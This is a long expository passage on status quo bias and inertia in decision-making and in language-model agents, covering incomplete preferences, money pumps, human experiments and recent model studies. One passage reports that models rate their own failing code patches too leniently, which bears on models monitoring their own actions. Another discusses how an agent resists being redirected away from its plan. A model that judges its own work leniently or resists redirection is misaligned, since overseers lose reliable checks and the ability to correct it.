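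Besides offering a counterexample, Thornley points out that the theorems people cite for coherence arguments don't establish the first step. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, takes completeness as an axiom and doesn't involve exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that sometimes do worse than an alternative and never do better, but it also assumes complete preferences. In the comments, a critic gives a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. They agree on the mathematics but still disagree about whether earlier writers made a serious mistake.

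Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) probably makes the best case for completeness, which it defends as a requirement of rationality. Thornley answers that the pump from A to B to A-minus permits the loss but doesn't force it, and that an agent that remembers what it turned down avoids it. The economists Cubitt and Sugden had found something similar much earlier. Their *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can be immune to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

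Wentworth later took the opposing view in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), which argues that the committee avoids losses but misses gains, so its members have a reason to sign a contract. The paper's example is again about pizza, but the login repair works as well. Suppose the agent can get from A-minus to A only through B. A quarter of the time, it has A-minus and is offered B, which the safety member vetoes. The rest of the time, it has B and is offered A, which the speed member vetoes. So it ends with A-minus 25% of the time and B 75% of the time.

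If the safety member gives up its veto altogether and the speed member gives up its veto one time in three, the agent still ends with B 75% of the time, but now ends with A the other 25%. Average speed is unchanged and average safety is a quarter of a point higher, so neither member is worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever the agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, as with A, A-minus and B. If no three options fit this pattern, the agent can treat options it can't rank as tied, and it already behaves like a utility maximiser. Incomplete preferences would therefore tend to disappear as agents bind or modify themselves.

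They call their argument intuitive rather than rigorous, and list several gaps in it. It assumes that the members agree on how likely each offer is, and that they ignore future offers when they vote but consider them carefully when they negotiate. That combination makes more sense if someone or something else does the planning, for example a designer or a training process that sets the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead.

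Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that an agent that looks ahead needs no contract. Petersen's agent considers whole courses of action, rules out any that it likes less than another available one, and avoids any that lost to an acceptable alternative at an earlier stage. Starting from A-minus, it would accept B because it can see that B leads to A. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs assume that the agent knows the structure of the choices ahead, and that its preferences contain no cycle in which any step is a strict improvement. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that doesn't look ahead, because its preferences never force it into a loss but it may still end up with one.

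A remaining worry is that the agent's early choices could rule out so much that it ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water. For agents that don't know what offers will come, Petersen proves that this narrowing happens only if new options appear, and that even then it has a fixed limit.

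A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves all the narrowing of the agent's choices to the first step. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to redirect the agent, because its initial choice of plans doesn't help much if it can't be redirected once it has started.

### Proposing B to an agent that has A

Suppose a developer sees that the agent is working on A and suggests B, which the agent can't rank against A. An agent that keeps its current plan in such cases will refuse. Making B faster doesn't help, since the agent would refuse even a plan at (10, 4). An agent that requires a new plan to be better by some margin will switch once the gain is large enough.

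An agent refuses to switch plans more often when it compares them on more criteria. If a new plan is equally likely to be better or worse on each of k independent criteria, the probability that it is better on all of them is 1/2^k, or 25% for two criteria and about 3% for five. A common rule in software forbids any change that breaks a passing test, which makes every passing test a criterion. Under that rule, a fix that passes 98 tests can't replace one that passes 95 if it fails any test that the old one passed.

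Adding the developer's request as one more criterion wouldn't be enough to make the agent switch to B. B would be ahead on speed and on following the request but still behind on safety, so the agent would keep A. The request has to take priority over the other criteria or change how the agent weighs them. If the developer says a point of speed is worth two points of safety, the agent can rank B above A.

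The developer can also revise B, since a version at (7, 5) beats A outright, or tell the agent to drop its plan and choose afresh. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, an agent without a current plan is no longer limited to plans that at least match it on every criterion, so a plan at (10, 4) would win on its total. Going back to planning when a task goes wrong, as Anthropic advises Claude Code users to do, may work partly for this reason.

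The agent doesn't need any of this resistance to avoid losses. If it remembers the plans it has rejected, it can accept B at once and still refuse A-minus afterwards. Its preferences don't rank A against B, so they allow the switch, and only the inertia rule prevents it.

Inertia also helps the developer after the switch. If the developer overwrites plan A with plan B directly, B becomes the current plan, and the agent will refuse to go back to A for the same reason it refused to leave A. An agent with complete preferences that ranked A higher would return to it at the first opportunity.

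## Status quo bias in people and in models

An agent that keeps plan A because it can't rank A against B is following a rule that a designer could write down or remove. People favour existing options without any such rule. A language model might also favour the existing plan when it judges two plans, because it learned from human writing.

### How much people favour the status quo

The best-known experiments come from Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. In a status quo version, much of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version,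 so the researchers could compare how often students chose a given investment in each version.

In 46 of 66 cases, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version, and least popular when something else was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to all the results. If a share n of people choose an option in the neutral version, then roughly

0.17 + 0.83n

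choose it when it is the status quo, and 0.83n choose it when another option is. They illustrate this with elections. If two candidates would otherwise split the vote evenly, the line gives the incumbent a win by 59% to 41%. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent gets 38.5% and each rival 20.5%. These figures are extrapolations from the questionnaire, which had nothing to do with voting.

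The same line would result if 17% of people always kept the status quo and everyone else ignored it. The status quo's advantage is 0.17(1 − n), where n is the share of people who would choose that option anyway, so it shrinks as preferences get stronger. An option that half of people would choose anyway gains about nine percentage points, and one that 90% would choose gains less than two. The advantage also grows with the number of options, to about 13 points with four equal ones, but only because each option starts with a smaller share. Samuelson and Zeckhauser looked for a separate effect of the number of options and found none.

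The researchers set the status quo in those questions, but in another part of the questionnaire, students created their own. They chose which aircraft an airline should lease for one year and then, after a new forecast, for the next. Changing the fleet cost nothing. The table shows how many students chose a large fleet in the version with the clearest result.

| Forecast for the year | As a first decision | After a year with the opposite forecast |
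|---|---|---|
| Good | 87% | 66% |
| Bad | 62% | 79% |

People's second-year decisions were biased towards their first-year decisions, so people with the same current forecast chose differently depending on what came before. One other version gave a similar result, but two others showed no significant effect.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions by Harvard's staff, who could choose among eight health plans in 1986. That year, 9.8% of those enrolling for the first time chose Blue Cross, the oldest major plan, while 31% of everyone else had it. In every age group, longstanding members were at least twice as likely as new ones to have Blue Cross, so age didn't explain the gap. In a typical year, fewer than 4% of staff switched plans. More switched when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan, mostly from the old Blue Cross plan to the new one. These staff moved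 to the nearest alternative, much like an agent whose proposer offers only small edits.

Some of this loyalty may have been sensible, because Blue Cross let members choose their doctors and switching to a rival plan might have meant leaving a doctor they trusted. The pension data avoid that problem but provide weaker evidence of bias. Every year, university staff could change for free how they split their future contributions between stocks and bonds, yet only 28% had ever done so. But new members mostly chose similar splits to old members, so the old members may have had little reason to change.

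### Why people keep what they have

The simplest explanation for why people keep the status quo is that they expect the switch itself to have drawbacks, or know less about the alternative. If these reasons are sound, keeping the status quo isn't a bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that their questions left little room for such reasons, but a replication makes this less certain.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found good support for the bias in three, where people favoured the existing division of a safety budget, the job they already had and, less strongly, the investments they had inherited. The exception was the question about the colour of a car on order. In the first sample, none of the four colours was significantly more popular as the status quo than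 as an alternative, and only two were in the second.

The car question was probably the cleanest test of the four. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and knows exactly what will arrive. Changing jobs means moving house and finding new friends, whether or not the question mentions it. The budget question produced the strongest bias, but it gave so little information that, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede, a participant could reasonably assume somebody had chosen the current division for a good reason. Some of the measured bias may therefore reflect sensible guesses about facts the questions left out.

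Another explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone comparing a new job with their present one weighs what they would lose more heavily than what they would gain. If they had started in the other job, the same weighting would have kept them there. Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubt that loss aversion fully explains status quo bias, because the bias also appeared in questions that didn't describe the options as gains and losses.

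Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that loss aversion isn't needed to explain status quo bias, because people act only when they have a motive, and an equally good alternative doesn't give them one. Gal adds that people's preferences are vague, so they often have no clear preference even when one option is slightly better. In one experiment, people who had been given a mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while others would pay only about $3 to get one. Gal reads these prices as the ends of a range in which people have no clear preference between the mug and the money, so they keep whichever they already have. This is close to the incomplete preferences in the models of Bewley and of Masatlioglu and Ok.

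To separate the two accounts, Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and offered to swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% kept their own. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, because nobody loses anything by exchanging one quarter for another. The experiment shows that inertia can occur without loss aversion, but not that loss aversion has no effect when the options really differ. Gal also cites a 1994 study in which the gap between buying and selling prices persisted after the researchers allowed for vague preferences.

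A third group of explanations involves commitment. People want to justify their past decisions, avoid regret and feel in control. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people asked an average of $1.96 to sell a lottery ticket that the experimenter had assigned to them and $8.67 to sell one they had picked themselves. Commitment can't explain all status quo bias, though, because people also favour a status quo they had no part in choosing.

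These explanations make different predictions, which a designer could test on a model that judges plans.

| Explanation | When the preference for the current plan should shrink |
|---|---|
| Switching costs or uncertainty | Switching is free and the judge knows both plans equally well |
| Loss aversion | The two plans are interchangeable |
| Commitment | Somebody else chose the current plan |
| Inertia | The alternative is clearly better |

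### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in *The Reversal Test* (2006), proposed a check that people can apply to their own opinions. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If so, they are treating its present value as at least a local optimum and should be able to explain why it would be one. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, since many people who oppose raising it with medical technology would also oppose lowering it.

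Suppose the coding agent has 30-minute sessions and rejects changing them to either 15 or 60 minutes. If it chose 30 after testing several lengths, that explains why it rejects both. But if 30 was just the software's default, it would be a coincidence for that to be the best length.

One objection is that any change is disruptive. Say 60-minute sessions would be worth 2 points more than the present 30-minute ones, 15-minute sessions would be worth 2 points less, and the disruption from any change loses 3 points. The agent is then right to reject both, even though 30 minutes isn't the best length. This defence works only if the loss from disruption outweighs the whole future gain. If the 2 points recur every month, the total gain exceeds the loss in the second month.

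Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* deals with this objection by using a case in which the change happens on its own. A poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset it with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless people act to prevent it. Someone who would let it rise, despite the disruption, has reason to think that a rise would have been good in the first place.

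Both tests need a quantity that can go up or down. Renewing a session at every click differs from a longer session in kind rather than amount, so testing a judge on that choice requires swapping the labels "current" and "proposed".

### Past spending and failing plans

Status quo bias doesn't require any prior investment. The students with inherited shares had neither chosen nor paid for them. *Sunk-cost reasoning* treats past spending as a reason to continue, even though nothing can recover it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of the aircraft maker Lockheed, which kept building an unprofitable airliner in the hope of recovering its investment. Its shares rose by 18% the day after it announced that it was cancelling the airliner. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources, for any reason, into a failing course of action.

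In the login repair, an agent that favours longer sessions because the site already has them shows status quo bias. If its reason is that it has already edited two files, that is sunk-cost reasoning, unless those edits also reduce the remaining work. If the tests keep failing and it spends more and more time on the same fix, it is escalating. A bare keep-or-discard loop can't reason from sunk costs because it compares only the plans' scores, but a language model that reads its own transcript has a record of the work that went into each plan.

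In Barry Staw's 1976 study, the standard experiment on escalation, some participants chose which of a company's two divisions should receive research money, while others were told that somebody else had chosen. All then saw the results and divided a second sum between the divisions. People were most likely to keep backing the original division if they had made the first decision themselves and it had turned out badly. Since the company had spent the money whoever made the first decision, sunk costs alone can't explain why personal responsibility mattered.

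### Language models given a failing investment

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran versions of Staw's experiment on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the version closest to Staw's, the model saw how the first investment had turned out and then divided $20 million. The table shows the average amount it gave to the division that had received the first investment, with 500 trials for each figure.

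| Who made the first investment | It went well | It went badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.4 million | $4.7 million |
| A predecessor | $14.2 million | $5.2 million |

The model moved most of the money away from a failing division, and moved slightly more when the original mistake was its own. Staw found the opposite in people, who put more money into a failing division when they had made the original decision. The model was just as willing to cut losses when it advised an executive who proposed reinvesting in a failing division, and it supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

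When two models discussed the decision over three rounds of messages, they escalated in 46.2% of trials if one decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% if they decided together as equals. However, the published figures are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues also give 46.2% and 99.2% as the average share of the money that went to one particular division, which would make the overall average about 73%, but they report 48.7%. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 99.2% escalation rate between equals is weak evidence.

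In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The executive's stock options depended on that division, and the prompt added a divorce, a child's college fees and the risk of losing the job. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of trials. Barkett and colleagues didn't run the same decision without these details, so the experiment can't show how much they affected the allocation or which ones mattered. The stock options also give the executive a financial reason to support the division, separate from any wish to justify past decisions.

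### Repeating the last choice

The investment task gave the model a good reason to switch. When neither option is better, models seem to repeat their choices much more than people do. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search for gold by choosing between two planets 100 times in a row. Each planet had gold on 25% of visits. In an earlier human experiment with equal odds, people split their choices about evenly. With the least random settings, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They almost always began with planet X, and after finding nothing they nearly always chose the same planet again.

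The planets were equally good, so the models, like the students with their quarters, had no reason to switch. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the models chose the better planet on 95% to 98% of visits. But the better planet was X, where they tended to start, so the result doesn't show how quickly they would abandon a bad first choice. The models also had to reply with a single letter, whereas most agents can write out their reasoning before they act.

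In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks one of six potions and then tries to guess its recipe. The 175 human players picked the same potion as in the previous round 54% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B repeated their previous choice more often than humans did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about as often. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did so less often.

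GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed potions correctly more often than people did because they found a recipe that worked and kept using it, but they did much worse in a surprise test on all six potions. Asking the models to reason step by step made Gemini switch potions more often than people did, but hardly changed GPT-5's choices. In a second task with a different design, most of the models again persisted with a goal differently from people, and Gemini was again the exception.

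Neither experiment included a better option partway through or an instruction to change course, so a model that repeats its last choice in these games might still switch promptly when asked. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Playing a biased person

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original questionnaire with language models. First, 1,100 people each answered one of three questions from the questionnaire in a conversation with a chatbot. A demanding conversation beforehand made people report more mental effort but didn't significantly change their status quo bias. Then GPT models received each person's age, sex, country and other details, along with the conversation so far, and had to answer as that person.

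The instructions made a large difference. When told to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", including status quo bias, GPT-4.1 produced effects of 2.2 to 2.8 on a scale that runs to about 3.1, compared with 0.04 to 0.79 for the human participants. With milder instructions, its results were closer to the human ones on two of the three questions. Replacing people's replies with random text made the predictions only slightly worse, so the models don't seem to have relied much on what each person had said.

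These effect sizes may not measure status quo bias, however. Pilli and Nallur report no effect for the investment question. But the effect was large, since 74% of people who already had the moderate-risk shares kept them and only 22% of those who had the high-risk shares switched to them. The reported figure of 0.09 matches a comparison between the 74% who kept moderate-risk shares and the 78% who kept high-risk ones, which shows only that people kept both at about the same rate. If Pilli and Nallur calculated the models' figures the same way, a model that always chose the same college job would score as highly biased, even though it ignored the status quo.

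Even with a sound measure, a model's biased answers don't show that it is biased itself if it was asked to imitate people. A model asked to predict people's choices has to give biased answers to be accurate when people are biased, and one asked to act like a biased person is following instructions when it does so. To test whether a model has the bias itself, researchers have to give it a decision of its own, with nobody to imitate, and see whether its choice depends on which option is the status quo. Pilli and Nallur also gave the models only the question and report that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were still biased, but the doubt about their measure may apply to this result too.

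The same distinction applies to the finance executive in the escalation study. The model may have kept funding the failing division because it was playing someone who would. The company loses the money either way, but the remedy differs. If the model is only playing a part, removing the executive's biography from its instructions should be enough.

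## How models judge their own earlier choices

Unlike status quo bias, choice-supportive bias requires the judge to have made the choice. It is hard to isolate in people because they can't forget their first answer on request, but a researcher can in effect make a language model forget its answer by deleting it from the transcript.

### Showing a model its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method on several models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Each trial had four steps.

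1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether a town's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers work out its confidence from the probabilities it gives the two options.
2. They present the question again, followed by either the model's answer or "xx" in its place.
3. They add advice that supposedly comes from another model, along with that model's accuracy, which ranges from 50% to 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it or is blank.
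4. The model gives a final answer, which may differ from its first.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the researchers hid its first answer from it and in 13.1% when they showed it. When they showed the answer and left the advice blank, Gemma never changed it. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between two runs of the same model, so the confidence figures are better evidence of bias. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, Gemma's average confidence did not change. Showing the answer made Gemma 21 percentage points too confident, although the answer gave it no new information about the town.

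Kumaran and colleagues checked three possible causes. One was that Gemma was copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so its response still depended on the question. Another possible cause was that text in the prompt outweighs facts that a model has to recall. But when they put all the facts in the prompt, using 400 invented cities, the gap was about as large as before.

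Finally, they told Gemma that the earlier answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. This is good evidence that the bias depends on whose answer the model thinks it is. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them, but all of these models are now at least a year and a half old.

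### Giving way too easily

The same experiment also found the opposite fault. When the advice disagreed with a hidden answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time. Some of that switching was reasonable, since an accurate adviser should change a model's mind. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses option a. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in b should fall to

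(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. With two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence in b from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy should have no influence, because it is no better than a coin toss, but Gemma still usually gave up its hidden answer unless its confidence was above about 77%. When the adviser had 70% accuracy, Gemma usually kept its answer only if it was at least about 96% confident.

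Agreement had close to the right effect, about 1.1 times the ideal change. Kumaran and colleagues therefore doubt that plain sycophancy explains the models' overreaction to disagreement, because they would expect it to exaggerate the effect of agreement too. They suggest that training on human approval may still have made models too deferential to anyone who disagrees.

When Gemma could see its answer, the two faults partly cancelled out. Opposing advice then made it switch 39.2% of the time and left it about 9 points overconfident on average, compared with 30 points underconfident when its answer was hidden. A coding agent with both faults might overrate its longer session while working alone, then drop it as soon as a developer expressed doubt, even if the developer was guessing. Choice-supportive bias is therefore weak evidence that an agent is hard to redirect. But Gemma only had to change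 one letter, and an agent that had edited two files might not switch so easily.

### Who wrote it and whose turn it is in

Chat models read a conversation as alternating turns by a user and the model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used these turns to test how ten models rate their own work. They compared a model's rating of a code patch in the user's turn of a new conversation with its rating of the same patch in its own previous turn.

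Models tended to rate a patch higher when it appeared in their own previous turn, especially if it had failed the tests. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored a passing patch above a failing one in 99% of pairs. That fell to 92% when the patches appeared in its own previous turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same previous-turn format, the figure stayed at 99%. So the format alone did little to stop a model telling good patches from bad, and the model was most lenient about code it had actually written. Khullar and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that check whether their own actions are safe.

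Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch hardly changed its ratings. This seems to conflict with the Gemma result, where a statement about authorship removed the whole bias. Both results could be true if such a statement can remove the bias but not create it, though neither team tested that.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed the turn without making the model the author. Tsui took ready-made errors, some as simple as "1 + 1 = 3", and put each one in either the user's turn or the model's. The size of the "blind spot" is

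1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own turn than for the same errors in the user's turn. At that average, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn would recover from only about 28 in its own.

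The models hadn't written these errors, so they can't have been recognising their own style. Tsui attributes the effect to the error's role in the conversation. The two conditions also set slightly different tasks. A model has to reply to a user's message, but when the error is in its own turn, it only has to continue, and it may stop there. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

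Tsui traces the problem to training data in which models almost never correct themselves. Fine-tuning one model on about 5,300 examples, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many examples of reconsidering earlier steps, had a small blind spot or none. However, Khullar and colleagues found that letting a model reason more didn't consistently make its ratings stricter, so this improvement may not extend to judging finished work.

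### Continuing a failed search

When an agent has just searched the web, its query is a small example of a current plan. If the results are irrelevant, it should write a new query instead of opening one of the pages. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this decision called IBIS (Inertia Bias in Information Seeking). It has 245 searches with irrelevant results and 209 with at least one promising page. Each model saw the same results twice, once as the outcome of a search it had made and once as information supplied by the user. Both versions included a reminder to search again if the results were no help.

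| Model | Irrelevant results rejected: own search | Irrelevant results rejected: outside information | Promising page opened: own search | Promising page opened: outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
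| Qwen3-Max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues put the gap in rejecting irrelevant results at roughly 15% to 30%, and their detailed figures range from 14 to 39 percentage points. But the models also opened promising pages more often when the search was their own, so part of the gap is a general readiness to click. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, separates that readiness from the ability to tell good results from bad. It measures the ability as

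d′ = z(share of promising cases opened) − z(share of irrelevant cases opened)

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, d′ is about 2.4 in both conditions, so the model could tell the cases apart equally well and differed only in its readiness to click. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rises from 1.6 to 2.1 when the results come from outside, which suggests that Gemini's judgement also suffered when the search was its own. Either way, the current query gets an undeserved advantage.

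The transcript presented the search as the model's own, but Qwen3-Max had written all the queries, and the researchers inserted them into every model's history. Qwen3-Max itself had one of the smallest gaps. The other models can't have been recognising their own queries, and may simply have learned that opening a page usually follows a search.

### Judging in a separate context

To address this, Zhang and colleagues' system makes important judgements outside the agent's history. A filter receives only the task, the query and the search results, and decides whether any page is worth opening. Before the agent's answer becomes final, a validator reorganises the reasoning into steps and checks whether each step follows from the facts it cites.

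On IBIS, GPT-4.1 with the filter rejected 87% of irrelevant results and still opened a page in 96% of promising cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the filter rejected only 76% of irrelevant results, fewer than it had rejected when they were presented as outside information. On 50 harder questions, an ordinary filter working within the agent's history reduced the average number of searches from 9.8 to 8.9, and the separate filter reduced it to 7.6.

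The full system, using GPT-4o, scored 61.8% on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general-purpose assistants. It scored 59.4% without the filter and 57.0% without the validator. Those drops are only four and eight questions, so luck may explain part of them. Removing the validator also removes a second check of the answer, so this comparison doesn't show that the separate context caused the improvement.

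Zhang and colleagues compared their validator with an ordinary one on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. GPT-4.1 scored 35.3% with the ordinary validator and 68.7% with theirs. But theirs also checks one step at a time, which could help even if it worked within the agent's own context.

A judge with less context can miss things. The filter sometimes rejected a page because the short preview looked irrelevant, even though the answer was further down. For example, it skipped an annual report because the preview showed only the title and date. The main agent also decides whether to accept the validator's objections with its whole history in view, so bias can return at that point.

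Training can also reduce the bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to make better decisions after a search, and it rejected irrelevant results almost equally often in both conditions (67% and 69%). *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning models on 2,500 examples removed more than 80% of the bias in memory tests and about 94% in evaluation tests. Some of the examples asked the models to assess the same feature in both a chosen and a rejected option.

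### Revising or starting again

Self-Refine (2023) raised hopes that models could improve their work by criticising it, although it hardly helped with mathematics. Jie Huang and colleagues looked more closely at reasoning the same year. According to Mirzaei's summary of their work in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models that didn't know whether their answers were right often made them worse by trying to correct them. Many of the gains that others had reported came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how models amplify a bias towards their own output as they refine it.

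Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, one for the first draft and two for each round, so a fair baseline should spend the same effort on fresh attempts. Mirzaei made this comparison on two sets of mathematics questions with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the baseline, Mirzaei had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, using as many tokens as the method being tested. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, it did worse than the baseline, though not always by a reliable margin. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored between 3.6 and 10.1 points below the baseline.

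Mirzaei also had each model choose the best of eight answers it had written. For the smallest model, taking the most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 points on one set of questions and 11.3 on the other. For the largest, the difference was at most 2 points. The smallest model chose poorly because it was a weak judge, not because it preferred its own work, since it had written all eight answers. When the smallest model ran the original version of Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer wrong, it approved every answer and so never retried.

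Counting answers doesn't work for a login repair, because two good programs rarely match. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) let small coding models retry up to eight times after failing, and varied what they saw before each retry. The table shows how many of 378 programming tasks the Qwen models eventually solved.

| What the model saw before retrying | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
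|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model improved more with a fresh attempt than when it was shown its program and the test output, though the latter still raised its score by 12.2 points compared with no retry. When models saw their failed programs, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task. Adding solved programs from other tasks made no measurable difference, so long prompts weren't the problem.

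Seeing a failed program hurt stronger models less. It lowered the score by 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks at its first attempt, but by only 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. If that pattern continues, the strongest models may lose little by revising. But this is an extrapolation, because Verma tested only six configurations, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) describes a method that revises a solution until revision stops changing it, then spends the remaining computation on a new attempt. With equal computation, the method matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks.

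### Own work, anchoring or missing information

These experiments suggest three possible reasons a model keeps an earlier answer or repeats its mistakes. It may prefer its own work. It may anchor on any attempt in its context, whoever wrote it. Or it may have no new information, so reviewing the answer gives the same result.

Verma's experiment can't distinguish a preference for one's own work from anchoring, because the models never saw anyone else's failed attempt at the same task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included that condition in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% after seeing one incorrect solution. Those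 solutions came from Nemotron and Qwen models, so a preference for its own work can't explain the drop. Stronger models lost much less accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell by at most about six points on any of four mathematics contests.

Warning models that a solution was wrong didn't stop them from producing similar ones. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They drew each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Even with the warning, the models' new solutions were closer to the incorrect one than solutions written from scratch were. Some models recovered when they found the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. Its accuracy fell from round to round as it repeatedly revised its own answers. Huang's and Xu's teams had seen the same decline in older models.

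Missing information explains less of models' failure to correct their errors than one might expect. In Verma's study, telling models which input had failed and what the program should have returned had no measurable benefit over telling them only that the program was wrong. Tsui found that the word "Wait", which contains no information about an error, helped models correct many errors that Tsui had inserted. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, and for those an agent needs a test or a person who knows better.

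A model's preference for its own work is easiest to see when it judges a finished answer. Gemma stopped favouring its own answer when it attributed that answer to another model, and GPT-5 judged its own patches leniently in a format where Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Anchoring shows up most clearly when a model writes something new, so in a keep-or-discard loop it affects the proposer more than the judge. An agent that sees its longer session might propose another version of its earlier work, leaving even an impartial judge with nothing better to choose. If the scorer lacks the information to tell the plans apart, replacing the judge or the proposer won't help.

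To get a fair judgement of the login repair, a designer can show a model both plans in a new context without saying which one is current. To get a different plan, the designer can ask for one in a context that doesn't contain the first, much as Cai and colleagues' flushing erased the conversation. In both cases, the designer still needs a test to show which fix works.

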